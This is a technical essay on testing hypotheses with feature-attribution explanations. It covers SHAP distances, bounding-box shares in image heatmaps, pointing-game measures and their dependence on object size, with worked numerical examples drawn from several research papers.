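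One common remedy is the z-score, which subtracts the average score of all data points for the same features and divides by the standard deviation. For SHAP values, it would show whether the points that satisfy the hypothesis are closer to the reference than points in general are. However, the z-score also depends on how spread out the scores are in each set of features. In one dataset, Samariya and colleagues found a point with a density of 1.20 in one set of three features and 21.30 in another. The lower density means the point was more isolated in the first set, but it looked more unusual in the second, where its z-score was −2.10, than in the first, where it was −1.25. Comparing the median with a control group's median is simpler, but the result depends on which points serve as controls.

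### Why keep $x_3$?

B depends only on the SHAP value of $x_1$, so a distance limited to what B depends on would leave out $x_3$ too. The feature $x_3$ was probably kept because of the informal hypothesis in the July 2023 version, that the model has learned that $x_3 = 0$ flips the effect of $x_1$. The reference explanation in that version also had positive values for both features. So B alone did not determine which features were relevant.

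Including every feature that appears in A or B is a poor general rule, although it would justify keeping $x_3$. In the road example, A requires a pedestrian in the picture, so the distance would include the attribution on the pedestrian even though the hypothesis is only about the attribution on the zebra crossing.

There is a better reason in the way SHAP treats interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, split a function into terms for single features, pairs of features, triples and so on. They show that each feature's SHAP value is an equal share of every term it takes part in:

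$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

Suppose that the three features in the experiment are independent and that $x_3$ is 0 as often as 1. The formula for the outcome, before the sigmoid and threshold, then has only two terms. One is $x_2$, and the other is the joint term $(2x_3 - 1)x_1$. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_3$ has a term of its own, so

$$\phi_1 = \phi_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x_3 - 1)\,x_1, \qquad \phi_2 = x_2.$$

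At $x_1 = -1$ and $x_3 = 0$, both features get an attribution of 0.5. A positive attribution for $x_1$ is therefore half of a joint effect, and $x_3$ gets the other half. For this formula the two attributions are always equal, so including $x_3$ in the distance only multiplies every distance by $\sqrt{2}$.

However, the forest learned from the thresholded outcomes, and thresholding creates further interactions that involve $x_2$. One example is a model that outputs exactly 1 for a positive outcome and 0 for a negative one. The following two points have the same $x_1$ and $x_3$, and both satisfy A. Their SHAP values are rounded and were computed assuming standard normal $x_1$ and $x_2$.

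| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | $\phi_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.30 | 0.01 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

B fails at the first point and holds at the second, although only $x_2$ has changed. Given only that $x_2$ is −0.2, the probability of a positive outcome is 42%. Learning that $x_1$ is −0.1 reduces it to zero, because $x_1$ is too small to outweigh $x_2$ whatever $x_3$ is. Most of the credit for $x_1$ at this point comes from that reduction, so its SHAP value is negative.

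Under these assumptions, B fails at 3 in 16 of the points that satisfy A, so the hypothesis would have a validity of only 81% even for a model that had learned the interaction perfectly. B is local to $x_1$, meaning that it can be checked without looking at $x_2$. The two attributions can still be strongly correlated, and here the attribution of $x_2$ does carry information about whether B holds. If the AUC compares points within A, as in the later definition, this may be why it fell when Cinà and colleagues removed $x_2$.

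The attributions are also connected because SHAP values have a fixed sum for a given output. If two points have the same output, the differences between their attributions must cancel out, so $\Delta_2 = -(\Delta_1 + \Delta_3)$. Including $x_2$ in the full distance between such points adds no independent noise. It counts the attribution differences for $x_1$ and $x_3$ a second time, so removing it loses no information.

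Interactions also have a visible effect in real data. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) trained a survival model on 9,932 people and plotted the SHAP value of each person's systolic blood pressure. People with the same blood pressure had different SHAP values, largely because high blood pressure raised the model's predicted risk more in younger people. So a distance computed from only the blood-pressure column of SHAP values still reflects differences in age.

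Lundberg and colleagues also introduced SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's own effect from the effects it shares with each other feature. After they removed the shared effects, people with the same blood pressure had nearly the same value. In the synthetic experiment, B could be a condition on the interaction value between $x_1$ and $x_3$. That would be closer to the informal hypothesis than a condition on the SHAP value of $x_1$, and it would give a clear reason for choosing which numbers to include in the distance.

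### Hypotheses that are not local

A hypothesis can name only one feature without being local to it. "$x_1$ is the most important feature" is true of the attribution (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and false of (0.5, 0.9, 0.3), though the value for $x_1$ is the same in both. A distance restricted to $x_1$ would be zero between the two. The hypothesis is local only to the full set of features, because any other feature could have a higher attribution than $x_1$. It can be split into the claims that $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$, that it matters more than $x_3$, and so on. Each of these claims is local to two features, but their combination still depends on every feature.

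The hypothesis that a model uses few features is not about any particular feature. For example, it could mean that at most two of ten features have a SHAP value above 1 in absolute size. Whether this holds can depend on any of the ten, so the comparison has to include them all. But the Euclidean distance over all ten is unsuitable. Two attributions both satisfy the hypothesis if one gives 19 to the first feature, the other gives 19 to the second, and each gives 0 to the rest, yet the distance between them is about 27. Comparing how many values exceed 1 in absolute size would fit the hypothesis better. Even then, having few such values does not prove that the model uses few features. As Bordt and von Luxburg point out, a feature can have an attribution of zero while taking part in several interactions whose effects cancel out.

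The full distance is the right choice for other purposes. Lundberg and colleagues grouped 2,000 people from a census dataset by all their SHAP values, to find people whose predicted incomes had similar explanations. Every feature was relevant to that goal, and the values were comparable across features because SHAP values are all in the units of the model's output.

Conditions on a share of the total are harder to classify. In an experiment with question-answering models, Cinà and colleagues test the hypothesis B that at least 30% of the attribution falls on the first sentence of a text. If the first sentence has 30 units of attribution and the rest has 60, its share is 33% and B holds. If the rest has 90 units, the share falls to 25% and B fails, even though the first sentence's attribution is the same. B is therefore not local to the first sentence, because the denominator includes the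 whole text, but it depends on the rest only through its total attribution.

Dividing every attribution by its total beforehand doesn't solve the problem, even though B then needs only the first sentence's share. Shares always sum to 100%, so "at least 30% is on the first sentence" means the same as "at most 70% is on the rest". The condition would therefore be local to two sets with nothing in common, as with the SHAP values that had to sum to 0.5. A requirement of at least 30 units on the first sentence, without any division, would be local to that sentence alone. But the number of units would be hard to choose, because 30 may be a lot for one text and very little for another.

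## Image attributions and the bounding-box problem

Subtracting one attribution from another entry by entry works for a table of patients, but with two photographs, the same pixel position may show a zebra crossing in one and the sky in the other. Cinà and colleagues encountered this when they moved from their synthetic table to images, and they call it the bounding box problem.

### Why pixel-by-pixel distances fail

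Suppose a picture is a four-by-four grid of cells, in which a crossing and a car each fill a two-by-two block. In each of three pictures, a model gives 1 unit of attribution to each of four cells and none to the others.

| Picture | Crossing | Car | Attribution | Distance from picture 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top left | bottom right | top left | 0 |
| 2 | bottom right | top left | bottom right | 2.83 |
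| 3 | top left | bottom right | bottom right | 2.83 |

In pictures 1 and 2, all the attribution falls on the crossing, so most people would call the explanations the same. In picture 3, it all falls on the car. But the heatmaps of pictures 2 and 3 each differ from picture 1's heatmap by 1 unit in eight cells, so both are at a Euclidean distance of √8 (about 2.83) from it.

This happens whenever two heatmaps $a$ and $b$ have no highlighted cells in common, because then

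$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = \lVert a\rVert^2 + \lVert b\rVert^2.$$

The right side depends on the values in each heatmap but not on where they are. A blank heatmap, which would mean that nothing in the picture mattered, would be at a distance of 2 from picture 1's heatmap, even closer than picture 2's.

Pictures 2 and 3 have identical heatmaps, so no distance computed from heatmaps alone can tell them apart. This applies to transport distances too, which measure how far the attribution in one heatmap would have to move to produce the other. To distinguish the pictures, we also need to know where the objects are.

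### The share inside the box

Cinà and colleagues use the objects' positions to reduce each heatmap to a single number:

1. Find the region of the picture that contains the object. Their synthetic pictures come with the coordinates of a bounding box for every shape. They also ran the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects in images, and matched its outlines to the boxes.
2. Compute a SHAP value for every pixel and add up the absolute values inside the region.
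3. Divide by the total for the whole picture, which gives the share inside the box.
4. Do the same for the reference picture, using that picture's own box, and take the absolute difference between the two shares.

If $R(u)$ is the object's region in case $u$ and $e_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, the share and the distance from a reference case $c$ are

$$s(u) = \frac{\sum_{p \in R(u)} |e_p|}{\sum_{p} |e_p|}, \qquad d(u, c) = |s(u) - s(c)|.$$

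If the object gets 40% of the attribution in the reference picture and 10% in another, the distance between the two is 0.3. In the grid example, the crossing's share is 100% in pictures 1 and 2 and 0% in picture 3, so picture 2 is now at distance 0 from picture 1, and picture 3 is at distance 1.

### What goes wrong with signed values

Cinà and colleagues describe adding absolute values, but the formula they print for the share has plain sums:

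$$\frac{\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} M_i e_i}{\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} e_i}.$$

Here $M_i$ is a mask that keeps only the pixels inside the box, and multiplying by $\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$ adds up the entries. For SHAP values, the denominator is then the model's output minus its baseline, which can be negative or zero. Some made-up examples show how far the two versions can diverge:

| Inside the box | Outside | Share with plain sums | Share with absolute values |
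|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | +4 | 60% | 60% |
| +6 | −4 | 300% | 60% |
| +6 | −6 | undefined | 50% |
| +5 and −5 | +1 | 0% | 91% |
| −1 | +3 | −50% | 25% |

With plain sums, the share is most erratic when the output is close to the baseline. If the outside total in the second row were −5.9 instead of −4, the share would be 6,000%. A few such pictures could fall on either side of a 10% threshold for reasons that have little to do with the object. The percentages that Cinà and colleagues report make sense only if both sums use absolute values, and they confirm in an appendix that they took absolute values for their photographs too. The printed formula is probably a mistake, then, but anyone who implements it as written will get different results.

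Taking absolute values keeps the share between 0 and 1 but discards direction. An object that raises the output by 6 gets the same share as one that lowers it by 6, so we cannot use the measure to test a hypothesis such as "the crossing makes the model more likely to predict danger". Errors in the attributions also no longer cancel. Suppose 10,000 background pixels should each have a value of zero, but sampling error gives half of them +0.001 and the other half −0.001. Their plain sum is 0, but their absolute values sum to 10. Estimating the SHAP values more precisely would shrink that 10 and raise the object's share, even though the model is the same.

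### MALeViC: is the red square big?

Cinà and colleagues first tried this distance in 2023 on MALeViC, a dataset by Pezzelle and Fernández from 2019. Its computer-generated pictures contain four to nine coloured shapes at random positions, and each shape has the label "big" or "small" depending on the other shapes around it. A shape is big if its area exceeds

$$T = \mathrm{Max} - k(\mathrm{Max} - \mathrm{Min}),$$

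where Max and Min are the areas of the biggest and smallest shapes in the picture, and $k$ is a random number that averages 0.29. If the areas range from 200 to 1,000 pixels and $k$ is 0.29, the threshold is 768 pixels and a square of 800 pixels is big. If the biggest shape had 1,400 pixels instead, the threshold would be 1,052 and the same square would be small.

Cinà and colleagues selected pictures that contain only squares and rectangles, exactly one of them red. The outlines of these shapes correspond directly to their bounding boxes. They trained a small convolutional network, a common type of image model, to predict whether the red shape is big or small. The network received only the picture, with no indication of which shape to classify. It was correct on 91.5% of the 200 test pictures.

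They then formulated eight hypotheses about where the attribution falls:

| Hypothesis | Shapes counted | Share of attribution | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | at least 10% | any |
| 2 | red | at least 10% | correct |
| 3 | red | below 5% | correct |
| 4 | red | below 5% | wrong |
| 5 | red, biggest, smallest | at least 30% | any |
| 6 | red, biggest, smallest | at least 30% | correct |
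| 7 | red, biggest, smallest | below 15% | correct |
| 8 | red, biggest, smallest | below 15% | wrong |

For each hypothesis, they used each picture that satisfied it in turn as the reference. The semantic-match AUC was high for all eight hypotheses, although for hypotheses 5 and 6 it varied widely with the choice of reference. The median distances were typically about 6 percentage points for hypotheses 1 to 4 and between 10 and 20 points for the others.

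The high AUCs are weak evidence, because the same share determines both whether a picture satisfies the hypothesis and how far it is from the reference. For hypothesis 3 with a reference share of 2%, every correctly classified picture with a share below 5% lies less than 3 points from the reference, and every other one lies at least 3 points away. The AUC among correctly classified pictures is therefore 1 for any network. The same is true for any reference share up to 2.5%.

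The median distances are more informative. References for hypotheses 3 and 4 have shares below 5%, so a median distance of 6 points means that at least half the pictures have less than about 11% of their attribution on the red shape. Cinà and colleagues infer that the red shape's contribution is limited in all explanations, but the median doesn't limit how large it can be in the other half of the pictures. If the figures for wrong predictions come from the test set, they are also based on very few cases, because the network misclassified only 17 test pictures.

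The biggest, smallest and red shapes together usually received less than half of the attribution. Only these shapes determine the label, so Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relies on spurious correlations, meaning patterns that happen to accompany the label in the dataset. In July 2023 they wrote that the results "strongly suggest" this, and in the 2024 version they replaced that phrase with "prove".

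The earlier wording is safer, because a network that followed the labelling rule exactly could still have attributions on other shapes. Suppose a red shape of 500 pixels and a smallest shape of 100 are always visible, and SHAP reveals two blue shapes of 1,000 and 900 pixels one at a time. Before either blue shape appears, the red shape is the biggest and counts as big. Once either appears, the red shape counts as small, and adding the other blue shape changes nothing. Each blue shape comes first in half the orders, so both get the same SHAP value, even though deleting the 900-pixel shape from the complete picture would not change the label.

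Cinà and colleagues do not separate the remaining attribution that fell on other shapes from that on the empty background, so it is unclear how much of it this explanation could account for. The red shape's size may also have kept its share low. With synthetic pictures, one could test the conclusion more directly by deleting a middle-sized shape or changing the background, without changing the label, and checking whether the prediction changes.

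### VOC2006: is there a vehicle?

For the 2024 version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues added photographs from the PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2006, or VOC2006. The dataset has 5,307 images with 9,507 annotated objects, which are either vehicles, such as buses and bicycles, or mammals, such as cows, dogs and people. A network with the same architecture as before learned to predict whether a photograph contains a vehicle, with 87.6% accuracy.

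Cinà and colleagues based the hypotheses on the first four for MALeViC but varied the cutoff. The median distance was about 0.45 for both "at least 90% of the attribution is on the objects" and "less than 10% is on the objects and the prediction is correct".

These two results let us estimate a typical share. In the first case, the reference has a share between 90% and 100%, so nearly all pictures have a lower share. If the median picture is 45 points lower, its share is between 45% and 55%. In the second, the reference has a share between 0% and 10%, and the median picture is about 45 points higher, which gives the same range. The median share is therefore about one half, compared with less than about 11% for the red shape in MALeViC. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network focuses substantially on the objects, as it should.

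A median share of one half doesn't mean that most pictures have a share near one half. Suppose five pictures have shares of 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% and 95%. Their median distance is 45 points both from a reference at 95% and from one at 5%. A network that ignored the object in two pictures out of five could produce the same two medians as one that always placed about half the attribution on it. References in the middle would help distinguish the two networks. From a reference at 50%, the median distance of these five pictures is 40 points, but it would be near zero if all the shares were near 50%.

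### What the box requires and what it leaves out

The boxes already existed for both datasets. A clinician who wants to test a hypothesis about fatty liver would first need someone to mark the liver in every scan. Automatic segmentation reduces this work, but the outlines still need labels. Even with the Segment Anything Model, Cinà and colleagues relied on the dataset's coordinates to match each outline to its shape.

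The analyst also has to decide which objects count. VOC2006 has about 1.8 annotated objects per photograph, and Cinà and colleagues summed the attribution over all the boxes. In a photograph of a dog next to a car, the total includes evidence both for and against a vehicle. A network that relied only on the dog could therefore have the same share of attribution inside the boxes as one that relied only on the car.

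Boxes can also overlap. Suppose a photograph has 100 units of attribution, with 40 in a rider's box, 50 in the motorcycle's, and 30 of those in both. The share inside the boxes is 60% if we count each pixel once, but 90% if we add the two boxes' totals. Cinà and colleagues' description fits either calculation. A rectangle around a motorcycle also contains some of the road behind it, a problem they avoided in MALeViC by choosing squares and rectangles.

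Finally, the share does not depend on how the attribution is arranged inside the box. Two photographs of dogs are at distance zero if each has 40% of its attribution on the dog, even if all of it falls on the head in one and on the tail in the other. That is correct for the hypothesis "at least 30% of the attribution is on the dog", but the box is too large for a hypothesis about tails.

### Smaller regions: parts of objects

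Marking parts instead of whole objects recovers some of this detail. Tursun, Kalkan and colleagues (2024), in *Part-based Quantitative Analysis for Heatmaps*, used datasets in which every image has masks for parts of the object. They scaled each heatmap to values between 0 and 1 and treated pixels above 0.5 as highlighted. For each part, they then computed an F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

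Recall is the fraction of the part's pixels that are highlighted. Precision should be the fraction of the highlighting meant for that part that falls on it, but a heatmap does not show which part any highlighting is meant for. Tursun and colleagues therefore use the fraction of all highlighted pixels that fall on the object instead. If a heatmap covers a dog's whole head and none of its tail, and 80% of the highlighting is on the dog, the head scores 0.89 and the tail 0.

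On 4,598 images, the median score over parts was 0.61 for ResNet-50, an image classifier with an error rate of 20.1%, and 0.39 for the older VGG-16, with an error rate of 28.4%. A small vision transformer had a median of 0.50, even though its error rate of 27.8% was nearly the same as VGG-16's. The scores therefore contain information that accuracy does not, although some of the differences may come from how the heatmap method works on each architecture.

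Tursun and colleagues summarise part scores over many images. They do not compute distances between images, but their scores would make this possible. Each dog photograph would become a row with one column each for the head, body and tail, and these columns mean the same thing for every dog. One could then compare two photographs column by column, as with patients, given a rule for parts that are out of view.

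Outlining parts takes more work than drawing a box. Tursun and colleagues say that people have to do it by hand because automatic methods fall short, but they consider the work manageable because only a test set needs annotating. The cutoff at 0.5 also loses information, since a pixel at 0.49 counts the same as a pixel at 0. If a few pixels have extreme values, the scaling can push the rest of a meaningful region below the cutoff.

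### Grouping segments by appearance

A user who draws boxes must already suspect which object matters. Schoop, Wedin and colleagues (2022), in *IMACS*, match parts of images by visual similarity instead, in order to compare two models without labelled regions. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Cut each picture into a grid of four by four segments and use a fast attribution method to choose the five that probably matter most.
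2. Estimate Shapley values for these segments by blurring segments and observing how the prediction changes.
3. Feed each segment into a third network, trained on a large collection of photographs. This network converts the segment into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for segments that look alike.
4. Group the embeddings into clusters with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each item to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, and compare the two models' attributions within each cluster.

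Schoop and colleagues tested this on 3,670 photographs of five kinds of flowers. They trained one network on the original photographs and another on a version with watermarks at random positions in half the sunflower pictures. When they put watermarks on half the test pictures of every kind, the first network was still 95.1% accurate, but the second network's accuracy fell to 79.6%. One of the clusters was almost entirely watermarks. The first network's attributions in this cluster were near zero, while the second network's average attribution was higher there than in any other cluster.

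A pixel-by-pixel comparison would have worked poorly on watermarks whose position varies between images, and a bounding box would have worked only if someone had known to draw it around the watermark. But the watermark was a favourable test case, because it looks much the same wherever it appears. A zebra crossing's appearance changes with the camera angle and the light, so its segments could end up in several clusters.

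In another comparison, Schoop and colleagues used unaltered satellite images. A network trained on European land-use images was 93.3% accurate on its own test set and 38.7% accurate on American images. Using IMACS, they found that in the American "residential" images this network gave high attributions to segments with vegetation, many of them from false positives. They regard this as the source of the confusion. The explanation is plausible, but they could not check it against a known cause because none had been planted in these images.

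Cutting pictures into segments discards each segment's position and surroundings, a limitation Schoop and colleagues acknowledge. The hypothesis "the model relies on crossings that have a pedestrian on them" would be hard to test if the pedestrian and the crossing were in different segments. A fixed grid can also cut one object into pieces. Similarity now depends on the third network, which may group segments by a texture or colour irrelevant to the user's hypothesis.

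### Aligning whole images

If all the pictures show the same kind of thing, one can align them and keep the whole heatmap. John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021), in *Canonical Saliency Maps*, do this for faces. They fit a three-dimensional face model to each photograph and to one standard frontal face, so that they can match each point in the photograph to a point on the standard face. They black out a small patch around each point in the photograph and record, at the matching point on the standard face, how much the network's confidence drops. A given pixel refers to the same place on a face in every resulting map, so one can subtract or average the maps.

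Averaging the maps revealed a pattern that was hard to see in single ones. John and colleagues expected a gender classifier to use the mouth, jaw and cheeks, but the average map mainly highlighted the corners of the eyes. They suspected eye make-up, because the network's training pictures showed celebrities. In a few photographs of people with and without make-up, the network's confidence in "male" always fell when men wore make-up, sometimes by enough to reverse the classification. The sample was small, but changing the face and running the network again gives more direct evidence than the map alone.

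John and colleagues also compared their method, which fully aligns the photographs, with no alignment and with alignment by a few key points. Full alignment did best on all three of their measures, which are based on changes in the classifier's confidence. Rough alignment leaves small errors in position, which blur an average map and may also make a pixel-by-pixel distance unreliable.

Alignment also causes a problem when it stretches or compresses a region. John and colleagues found that the points of their face model were sparse on the nose and dense at the sides of the face. They added up the drops from all patches that covered a pixel, so the nose stood out only after they divided each total by the number of patches. SHAP values need a different correction. If a region of four pixels with a value of 1 each expands to 16 pixels, leaving the values unchanged would raise the region's total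 from 4 to 16. Giving each pixel 0.25 keeps the total at 4.

Brain scans can also be aligned, because healthy brains share a basic layout. Researchers commonly warp each scan to a standard template, so that an anatomical atlas can assign every point to a named region. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2019) used an atlas to analyse the heatmaps of a network that classified Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans. Most earlier studies of this kind had judged the heatmaps by eye.

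*Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research* (Wang, Honnorat and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how far heatmaps from three attribution methods overlapped with a map of the disease from a large meta-analysis. This provides an external standard, but it only tests whether the heatmaps agree with medical knowledge. If a network relied on something else, a faithful heatmap would overlap less with the map than an unfaithful one that highlighted the expected regions.

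The review *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) describes three ways to summarise the attribution in a brain region: its sum, its mean, and its increase over that of people without the disease. Comparing against healthy people provides the kind of control group that the synthetic experiment with three features lacked. The mean corrects for region size, which can change how the regions rank. A region of 1,000 points with an attribution of 0.02 each has a sum of 20, while a region of 100 points with 0.1 each has a sum of 10 but a mean five times as high.

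## What the share of attribution inside a box measures

Cinà and colleagues used the share of attribution inside a box to test hypotheses about a model. Computer-vision researchers compute nearly the same number to grade attribution methods, assuming that a good heatmap highlights the object the label names. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, describes two such scores, the pointing game and its energy-based variant, as widely used. All of these scores depend on how much of the picture the object covers, and papers often don't report that proportion.

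### The measures on one heatmap

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. A picture counts as a hit if the pixel with the highest attribution lies inside the object's box. An attribution method's score is the share of pictures that are hits.

*Score-CAM* (2019) replaced the single highest pixel with a sum over the heatmap and called the result the energy-based pointing game. In the version that Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023) give in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, it is

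$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p \in R} e_p^+}{\sum_{p} e_p^+},$$

where $R$ is the set of pixels in the box and $e_p^+$ is the attribution of pixel $p$ if that is positive and 0 if it is not. Relevance mass accuracy, as Murphy and Shrestha (2026) define it in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, is the same fraction with the object's exact outline in place of the box.

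Intersection over union requires a threshold $\tau$. If $H$ is the set of pixels with an attribution of at least $\tau$, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap R|}{|H \cup R|}.$$

Suppose a picture has 16 pixels with the attributions below. The box contains the four bold pixels, and the object fills all of the box except the pixel with the value 1.

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{4} & \mathbf{3} & 0 & 1 \\ \mathbf{-4} & \mathbf{1} & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 5 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

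| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | the highest value, 5, is outside the box | miss |
| Energy-based pointing game | 8 of 16 positive units | 50% |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 7 of 16 positive units | 44% |
| Intersection over union, threshold 2.5 | 2 of 5 pixels | 40% |
| Share inside the box, absolute values | 12 of 20 units | 60% |

The −4 accounts for a third of the box's total in absolute value, but the two measures based on positive attribution leave it out. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) instead rescales each heatmap so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then computes the energy-based score. In this example, every pixel with no attribution would rise to 0.44, and the score would fall from 50% to 26%. Rescaling does not change the score of a heatmap whose lowest value is already 0.

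The measures also differ in how they respond to magnitude. If the 5 outside the box were 500, the pointing game would still record a miss and intersection over union would still be 40% at the same threshold, but the energy-based score would fall below 2%. If the 5 were 3.9, the miss would become a hit, while the energy-based score would rise only from 50% to 54%. Intersection over union depends heavily on the threshold. At 4.5, only the pixel outside the box counts as highlighted, so the score is 0.

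*G-CAME* (2023) compares two methods for explaining object detectors, G-CAME and the older D-RISE. The pixel with the highest attribution was inside the correct box in 98% of G-CAME's heatmaps and 86% of D-RISE's. But G-CAME placed more than 65% of its attribution inside the box, and D-RISE only 18.4%. So D-RISE's highest pixel was usually in the right place, even though most of its attribution was outside the box.

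### The effect of size

A uniform heatmap gives every pixel the same value and so contains no information about the model. Its share inside a box is the fraction of the picture that the box covers. More generally, if an object covers a fraction $a$ of the picture and each of its pixels gets $k$ times the attribution of a background pixel, its share is

$$s = \frac{ka}{ka + 1 - a}.$$

| Area of the object | $k = 1$ | $k = 3$ | $k = 10$ |
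|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 87% |

An object that covers 2% of the picture gets only 17% of the attribution even if the heatmap highlights it ten times as strongly as the background. An object that covers 40% of the picture gets 40% of the attribution from a uniform heatmap.

In the MALeViC experiment, Cinà and colleagues tested whether at least 10% of the attribution fell on the red shape. The meaning of this threshold depends on the shape's area, but they give no area baseline. If the red shape covers 2% of the picture, a share of 10% means that its pixels get on average about 5.4 times as much attribution as the other pixels. If it covers 10%, a uniform heatmap also reaches the threshold. Shapes labelled "big" also cover more pixels on average than those labelled "small", so the hypothesis is easier to satisfy for big shapes whatever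 the network does. In VOC2006, a share of about one half would be unremarkable if the boxes covered half of a typical photograph.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) had already introduced a measure that corrects for size, the outside-inside relevance ratio:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{mean positive attribution per pixel outside the box}}{\text{mean positive attribution per pixel inside the box}}.$$

In the example with 16 pixels, the mean is 8/12 outside the box and 8/4 inside, so $\mu$ is 1/3. A uniform heatmap has a ratio of 1 for a box of any size. When all values are positive, $\mu$ is $1/k$, so the share and the area are enough to calculate it.

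A high ratio suggests that the classifier uses a lot of context. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) reports the ratio for the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC 2007 and concludes that context matters little for aeroplanes and sheep. Inaccurate boxes still affect the ratio. As *Analyzing Classifiers* notes, the box around an aeroplane photographed at an angle during take-off contains a lot of sky. The sky pixels can lower the mean inside the box and make context look more important than it is.

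Correcting for size does not always help. Suppose a zebra crossing contributes 5 units in every photograph and the background another 5, however near the crossing is to the camera. The crossing's share is then 50%, which matches its constant contribution. But $k$ falls from 9 when the crossing covers 10% of the picture to 1.5 when it covers 40%. The correction is most useful when the background attribution is mostly noise, since the total noise grows with the number of pixels. Reporting the area alongside the share lets readers calculate $k$ themselves.

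Recent papers don't always report it. Murphy and Shrestha compare their new attribution method, Reveal-IG, with seven others on an ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50. They calculate relevance mass accuracy for 879 images and leave out images in which the object covers 2% or less. Their results include these:

| Method | Relevance mass accuracy | Sensitivity-n |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 48.8% | −0.004 |
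| Integrated Gradients | 51.8% | 0.020 |
| Reveal-IG | 59.6% | 0.080 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 61.4% | 0.021 |

Sensitivity-n measures how well the attributions of a random set of pixels predict the change in the output when those pixels are removed. Plain gradients are useless by this test, yet 48.8% of their positive attribution falls on the object. The results table has no row for a uniform heatmap, so it is unclear how much of that share is due to the area of the objects. Excluding very small objects removes the most extreme cases, but an object that covers 3% of its image is still averaged with one that covers 60%. Murphy and Shrestha are careful to treat relevance mass accuracy as a test of alignment with the foreground and to test faithfulness separately.

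### Grading the model or grading the method

*Score-CAM* treats attribution outside the box as noise that counts against the method, while *Analyzing Classifiers* treats it as evidence that the model uses the background. In *Score-CAM*, more than 60% of the attribution falls inside the box, which the paper takes as a sign that its heatmaps contain little noise.

A simple model shows why the score cannot settle which interpretation is right. Let $r$ be the share of the model's actual reliance that falls on the object, and suppose that a fraction $n$ of the attribution is noise spread evenly over the picture. The expected share is then

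$$s = (1 - n)\,r + n\,a.$$

Suppose the object covers 20% of the picture and gets 30% of the attribution. The heatmap could be noiseless and come from a model that relies on the background for 70% of its decision ($r = 0.3$, $n = 0$), or it could be 87.5% noise and come from a model that relies only on the object ($r = 1$, $n = 0.875$). The share gives one equation in two unknowns, $r$ and $n$, and averaging over more pictures doesn't add a second equation.

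High scores are ambiguous too, because a method that outlined the main object in every picture, without using the model, would score highly even for a model that relied only on the background.

In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) applied eight attribution methods to two versions of ResNet-50, an ordinary one and one trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. On 1,500 ImageNet images, the average share of attribution inside the box was higher for the robust network with every method, by 7 to 20 percentage points. With Integrated Gradients, it rose from 50% to 65%.

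The methods were the same, so the scores depend on the model. They may be higher for the robust network because it relies more on the objects, or because the methods describe it more accurately. Wang, Fredrikson and Datta favour the second kind of explanation, that gradients in robust models align better with nearby class boundaries. They also warn that bounding boxes are imperfect ground truth, since many miss relevant objects or are too large.

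Rao and colleagues use the energy-based score to judge and train models. During training, they reward a network for classifying correctly and for placing its positive attribution inside the boxes. A higher score afterwards is weak evidence that the network now relies on the object, because training optimised the score directly. Their test on pictures of birds is more convincing. Landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water in the training pictures, but either kind could appear on either background in the test pictures. Training with a small number of boxes improved accuracy on the test pictures, which a network that relied on the background could not have achieved.

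### Models that must use a known region

To grade a method fairly, one needs a model that is known to rely on a particular region. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, created such models by modifying the training data:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and assign the labels at random, so that the birds no longer predict the label.
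2. Alter every picture with a positive label in some way, for example by adding a watermark.
3. Train a network and keep it if its test accuracy exceeds 95%. Without using the alteration, it could expect only 50%.

They measured the share of absolute attribution that fell in the altered region. They also measured it in the corresponding region of unaltered pictures, because the absence of a watermark is also evidence. Since the network had to rely almost entirely on this region, the share should have been close to 100% regardless of the region's size.

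Of the 100 trained networks, 70% passed the accuracy test. None of the five attribution methods consistently placed close to 100% of the attribution inside the region. SHAP did best, with an average share of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the picture on average. By the formula above, a pixel in the region got roughly 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it. SHAP's performance varied with the type of alteration, and it was better at detecting a watermark's presence than its absence.

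In these tests, a low score means the attribution method has made an error. The tests also show that a threshold can be too strict. In the road example, the hypothesis required at least 80% of the attribution to fall on the zebra crossing. A model that relied entirely on the crossing could miss that threshold if SHAP performed as it did in these tests.

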